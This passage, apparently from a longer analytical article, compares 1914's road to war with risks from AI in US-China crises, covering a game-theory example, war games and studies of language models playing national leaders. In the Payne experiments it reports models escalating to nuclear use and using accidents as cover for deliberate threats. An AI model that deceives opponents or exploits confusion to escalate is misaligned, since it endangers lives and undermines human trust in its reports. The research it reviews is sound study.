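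Keir Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, denies that German leaders lost control of events or attacked because they feared that their enemies would move first. Lieber writes that they went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, knowing that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. Moltke's gloomy predictions fit this account, but Van Evera quotes a report from the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin that the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks.

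Snyder replied to Lieber in 2008, in an exchange published as *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*. Defenders of the theory can answer that it does not require anyone to expect a quick victory. A general can expect a terrible war and still think that attacking now offers better odds than defending later. This answer works well for preventive war but poorly for preemptive war, which depends on a fear of being attacked within days.

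Lieber also notes that scholars largely derived these theories from 1914 and then often used 1914 to test them, so other wars are a better test. The political scientist Dan Reiter found very few preemptive wars since 1816. The Carnegie Council lists three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. If Lieber is right about Germany, only two of these may qualify. Preventive wars are much more common, at least if one believes attackers' stated reasons.

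James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* examined the broader claim that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage, and found the European evidence "decidedly mixed". The claim is supported by the fact that the nuclear age has coincided with peace among the major powers, and that neighbours have fought each other much more often than distant states have. Neither fact is specific to surprise attack. Reiter's count doesn't rule out that fear of surprise may have made some crises worse without being the main cause of a war.

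### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when fear alone is enough to start a war. Suppose that peace is worth 0.5 to each of two states, that winning a war is worth 1 and losing 0, and that fighting lowers each side's result by 0.3, whoever wins. A state that strikes first wins with probability 0.6, and the other with probability 0.4. If both strike at once, each wins with probability 0.5. The table gives one state's expected result.

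| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| **State strikes** | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is about to strike. Striking is worth 0.3 − 0.1*p* on average, and waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.4*p*. Striking is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3, so the state has to be fairly sure that an attack is coming.

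Now suppose the first striker wins with probability 0.75 and its victim with probability 0.25. Striking is worth 0.45 − 0.25*p*, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.55*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/6. Both states still prefer peace, but either one does better by striking if it thinks the chance that its rival will strike is above 1/6. Each has a reason to suspect the other, because both can do the same calculation.

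A state would attack a rival it knows to be peaceful only if the first striker's chance of winning exceeded 0.8. Game Theory 101's online lesson *Preemptive War* gives the general condition, which is that the advantage of striking first must outweigh the costs of war. The advantage is rarely that large, which may be why Reiter found so few cases.

Finally, if the odds are the original ones but peace is worth only 0.25 to one state, that state attacks whatever it believes about its rival. Attacking gets it 0.3 rather than 0.25 if the rival waits, and 0.2 rather than 0.1 if the rival attacks. This is the case of intent, and it is close to Fischer's account of Germany. Slower trains or better communications would not have reassured such a government, because it was not attacking out of fear.

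### Four ways AI could make a crisis less stable

AI could change the numbers in this example in several ways. Michael Horowitz describes many of them, along with the counterarguments, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He warns that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces.

**Less time to check warnings.** In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Developers have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones, and an enemy might be able to fool the trained system. Horowitz also worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would trust the machine. He cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated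 aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid.

In the worked example, a lack of time is most dangerous when striking first already brings a large advantage. Suppose leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is attacking, and their warning system detects nine attacks in ten but also raises a false alarm one time in ten when there is no attack. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 32 per cent. With the milder odds they should wait, since the threshold for striking is 2/3, but with the steeper odds the threshold is 1/6 and they should strike. If they have time for a second, independent check of the same quality and it finds nothing, the chance falls back to 5 per cent and they should wait in both cases.

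**Automated or pre-delegated responses.** If AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear that it will lose, or that its leaders will be killed, before it can decide anything. It could plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter without modern AI for a related purpose. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

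A fully automated response is the closest parallel to the timetables of 1914, and in one respect it could be worse. The tsar cancelled general mobilization at the last minute on 29 July, but an automated response might not leave leaders that chance. A guaranteed response can also give leaders less reason to fire early, because they are confident that their country would retaliate even if they were killed.

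AI could help a country find an enemy's forces faster. Drones and software that combines many sources of intelligence could help it follow missiles carried on trucks, and sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could help it track submarines. If a country could find most of its rival's nuclear weapons, it would gain a real advantage by striking first, and the rival would feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them.

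Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. The attacker would have to locate the trucks across a large country, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved, all at roughly the same time. Small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications, and covering even the known chokepoints would take very many sensors. AI software has since advanced faster than the expert forecasts he cites, so his case now depends more on the physical obstacles.

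**Belief in an AI advantage.** In the worked example, a state that believes it will win three times in four by striking first will act on that belief, even if its true chance is much lower. Brookings warns that AI could suggest a path to the quick "decapitation" of an enemy's leadership. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most dangerous early on, when a technology's reputation may exceed its performance.

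Foch's arithmetic about machine guns is a good precedent for such mistakes, and Snyder's account of how armies plan gives a reason to expect more of them. This route to war seems the most plausible of the four because it requires no breakthrough. The mistakes would also be hard to correct if AI resembles cyber weapons, whose strength, Gavin notes, is very difficult to measure before someone uses them.

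### What could keep a crisis stable

AI could also give leaders more time to think, by detecting a missile launch sooner or helping to expose a false alarm. Horowitz notes that militaries may trust such systems too little and miss this benefit. Much depends on whether governments use the extra minutes to check the warning or to fire sooner.

Governments have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the United States to keeping a "human in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks armed forces have their own reasons to want human control, since they dislike unreliable weapons and leaders dislike losing their freedom to decide. These promises do not cover the drones, ships and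 aircraft that would probably meet first in a crisis over Taiwan. They also achieve less if the human simply approves whatever the machine recommends.

The largest difference from 1914 is that a nuclear power can retaliate after being attacked. In the worked example, raising the cost of war from 0.3 to 1 moves the threshold from 1/6 to 3/4, even with the steeper odds. Horowitz expects states confident they can retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks vulnerable states such as North Korea or Pakistan may be more tempted by automation. The ability to retaliate therefore protects least where AI makes hidden forces easiest to find.

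Software is also easier to change than a railway timetable, and Gavin notes that cyber tools can adapt even during a war. A general staff that relied on software might offer its leaders the kind of alternative that Moltke said he could not improvise. But a rival can't predict a plan that may change overnight. A hidden software attack could also give a much longer head start than mobilization did in 1914, and Gavin thinks that the chance to blind an enemy's command systems might create large first-mover advantages. By Van Evera's reasoning, AI-enabled plans would probably constrain their own leaders less than the railway plans did and alarm the other side more.

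Gavin also notes how little the governments of 1914 knew about one another's plans, or even their own. He suggests that Europe needed something like a United Nations for rivals, a NATO for allies, and national security councils in which soldiers and civilians had to share their plans. Such a council might have told Bethmann about Liège, and a modern one could ask, before a crisis begins, what an AI system will do.

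### How far 1914 is a guide to East Asia

In *The Lessons of 1914 for East Asia Today*, Ja Ian Chong and Todd Hall (2014) think the familiar comparison of China with imperial Germany, and of the United States with Britain, is of limited use. China has no neighbour that threatens it with invasion as Russia threatened Germany, and it cannot blockade or invade the American mainland. Nuclear weapons make it nearly suicidal for one great power to try to conquer another. Many Europeans in 1914 also believed that nations were locked in a struggle for survival, a belief that Chong and Hall find only at the fringes today.

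All of this weakens the incentive to strike first, though it doesn't rule out a limited war. In 2014 they could argue that nuclear competition had declined since the Cold War, but that part of their argument is weaker now that China has greatly enlarged its arsenal.

Chong and Hall do draw lessons from 1914 about complicated security commitments, domestic political pressure and repeated crises. France, for example, feared that Russia would soon be strong enough to lose interest in their alliance, so it tied itself more closely to Russia and accepted the risk of a war over the Balkans. Chong and Hall see reason for caution in East Asia's network of bilateral commitments. Such commitments can make backing down look almost as bad as fighting. A government in that position resembles the state in the worked example for which peace is worth only 0.25, and it could choose war with or without AI.

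## What war games, experiments and a near-incident show about AI

Researchers have tested parts of the warning's last two steps, which concern AI's speed and a runaway crisis between the United States and China. The tests used human players and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one reported case from 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

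### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organization RAND, describes the war game that best supports the warning. The players faced a crisis in the Pacific with forces that included autonomous systems. To signal resolve, they gave these systems more or less freedom to act. The systems' speed then led to escalation that RAND calls inadvertent, although "accidental" would be more accurate if a machine fired when no commander wanted it to. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

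Taylor thought the governments of 1914 used their war plans in a similar way, to frighten one another into giving way. The RAND exercise was a single exploratory game. RAND did not replay the same crisis with slower machines, so the game cannot show how much of the escalation was due to speed.

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran something closer to an experiment, described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security played two tabletop games. They led Green, a country that had promised to defend a small ally against Purple, a nuclear-armed rival. The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the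 other learned only that Purple had some AI. Purple's moves were fixed in advance and grew more violent each round.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices, and most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure. The groups also gave similar ratings for the risk of nuclear escalation later on. They did differ in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes, while those who didn't hit back harder, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

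CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but the game was too small to support that claim. With 29 players in two groups, it could have detected only a large effect, and CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States. The game also varied what players knew about the rival's AI without making anyone decide faster, so its results contradict RAND's less than they seem to.

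CSIS and RAND disagree about how many decisions leaders will hand over to machines. CSIS thinks no senior leader is likely to delegate all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, whereas players in RAND's war game deliberately delegated some. CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on past events would treat war as rare and so be slow to conclude that an attack was coming. RAND is more worried about how machines will interpret an opponent's behaviour.

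The CSIS players sent extra reconnaissance forces to find out what Purple was doing, although they realized that Purple's systems might mistake this for preparation to attack. Russia's preparatory measures of 24 and 25 July 1914 carried the same risk. Players also discussed attacking the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down. CSIS warns that such an attack could set off an automated retaliation system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter.

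### Language models in charge

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each govern an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy could take up to three actions and send any number of messages. The 27 options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

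All five models escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the scenario began calm. They built up their forces against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Their sudden escalations were hard to predict. But the models date from 2023. The experiment also can't show whether people would have done better, because no human players faced the same situations.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

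Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The two sides moved simultaneously. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

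The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne showed the models only descriptions of the actions, but gave each action a number for the analysis: 125 for hinting at nuclear weapons, 450 for a first limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions.

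Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
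| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under a deadline. It held back and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but it used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its opponents had often concluded from its earlier restraint that it was bluffing, much as Bethmann had concluded that Russia was.

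GPT-5.2 was cautious without a deadline and reckless with one, but this supports the warning less than it seems to, because the model could reason for as long on the last turn as on the first. Under the deadline, waiting meant losing, which is closer to the German fear of a stronger Russia in a few years' time than to the rush of 30 July to 1 August. The other two models' average actions barely changed, and Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios.

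The design also pushed the models towards escalation. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and several briefings said that backing down would lose allies or invite new challenges. In one scenario, Payne's briefing said that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". Gemini launched a full nuclear war on the fourth turn of that scenario, the only time any model did so deliberately. In the same scenario, Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence, opened without escalating and eventually won.

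Payne reports a modest first-mover advantage because the side cast as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. That is close to an even split, and both sides moved at once, so the result is weak evidence about whether striking first helps.

The accidents in Payne's games are more useful for thinking about a real crisis. Every action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model intended. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games and caused two of the three full nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. A model could have publicly announced its mistake, but in the reasoning Payne quotes, models looked for ways to exploit the confusion, for example by using an accident as cover for a deliberate threat. Payne set the accident rate himself,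 so the games show how an accident might spread but not how often to expect one.

Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. Payne also cites experiments on people by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because humans have less control. If governments come to believe that, they will have a reason to choose the same settings as RAND's players.

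### What moves a model towards war

Long games make it hard to tell which part of a situation a model is reacting to. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) instead described a possible military intervention to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how definitely it would order an invasion. He wrote five scenarios and set each of seven details to high or low, which made 640 versions. He ran each version 100 times.

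The average answer was 35. Strong public support at home raised it by about 26 points and good odds of victory by about 23. Heavy military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points. A closing window of opportunity, the classic motive for preventive war, made almost no difference.

When Chupilkin repeated one scenario with four other models, the average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, although he calls the results "remarkably consistent" across models. The closing window, which had no noticeable effect on GPT-4o-mini's score, raised Claude's by 19 points. A government in Germany's position in 1914 might have got quite different advice depending on which of these models it consulted. However, the models are old and mostly small, and each answer was a single decision with no opponent to respond. Oddly,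 every scenario also ends by asking whether to invade Country B, even the one in which Country B is the ally requesting help. That scenario got the highest scores.

WarAgent (2023), by Wenyue Hua and colleagues, used language models to play the countries in simulations of the world wars, including the outbreak of the first. The models' training text very likely includes many retellings of Tuchman and Taylor, so if the simulated powers rush to mobilize, the simulation may be repeating the timetable account rather than testing it. Disguising the countries' names would do little to prevent this, because few other crises begin with the murder of an empire's heir and end with an invasion through a neutral neighbour.

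This objection also applies, though less strongly, to Payne, because his states resemble the Cold War superpowers. He answers that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that the models behaved very differently from one another, which would be unlikely if they were all reproducing the same history. That defence is weaker for 1914, because the models' training data include how the crisis ended. A more interesting experiment would change one fact, such as giving Germany an up-to-date plan for fighting only in the east, though there would be no historical record to check the result against.

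### The Chinese ship

Most of the experiments put a model in a leader's place, but in the one reported case a model did an analyst's work. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated in the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

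*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and circulated the result. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation.

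This account comes from four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the preparations for boarding. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted, and China might only have protested.

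If the account is right, it is evidence that AI can bring the United States close to a confrontation with China, though not through machines retaliating against each other, as the warning describes. People believed a false report and made plans, and nothing known about the episode suggests that they lacked time to check. The report looked like the documents they were used to trusting. This is close to Horowitz's worry about officers who trust a machine too much. The episode is also a counterexample to the CSIS argument that algorithms would lean towards ordinary explanations, since this one produced a rare and alarming explanation for a ship's cargo.

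The best parallel from 1914 is the misread telegram from London that led the Kaiser to halt his troops outside Luxembourg on 1 August. Both errors did limited damage because the orders still passed through people who could stop them.

The late check on the Chinese ship is only partly reassuring. If it was a routine review, the safeguard worked, though it should have come before the aircraft took off. If it depended on one official's suspicion, another false report could get through. Schuler cites CNN's finding that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed for an "AI-first" force since January 2026. Speed could matter here even without a flash war, because more errors will reach commanders if analysts can produce finished reports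 faster than anyone can check them.

### A channel for incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for communicating about incidents. The political scientist Erica Lonergan considers the arrangement a confidence-building measure, a step that helps rivals avoid misunderstandings without limiting their weapons.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz had proposed something similar, an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The proposed agreement would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

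What such a channel can do depends on which incidents the agreement covers. An agreement limited to drones and other autonomous vehicles would not have applied to the case of the Chinese ship, because the AI involved was a chatbot on an analyst's computer. The American military had to find the mistake itself, and even a broad agreement would not have changed that. The channel would have been most useful an hour or two later, if the boarding had gone ahead and Washington had needed to explain that it had acted on a false report.

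Beijing would then have had to believe the explanation. In Payne's games, the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a government that deliberately does something aggressive has good reason to call it a mistake. Routine exchanges about small incidents might help, because each side would learn how the other behaves when it is telling the truth.

The rulers of 1914 could also contact each other directly, but the Kaiser's telegram to the tsar on 29 July delayed Russia's general mobilization by only a day.
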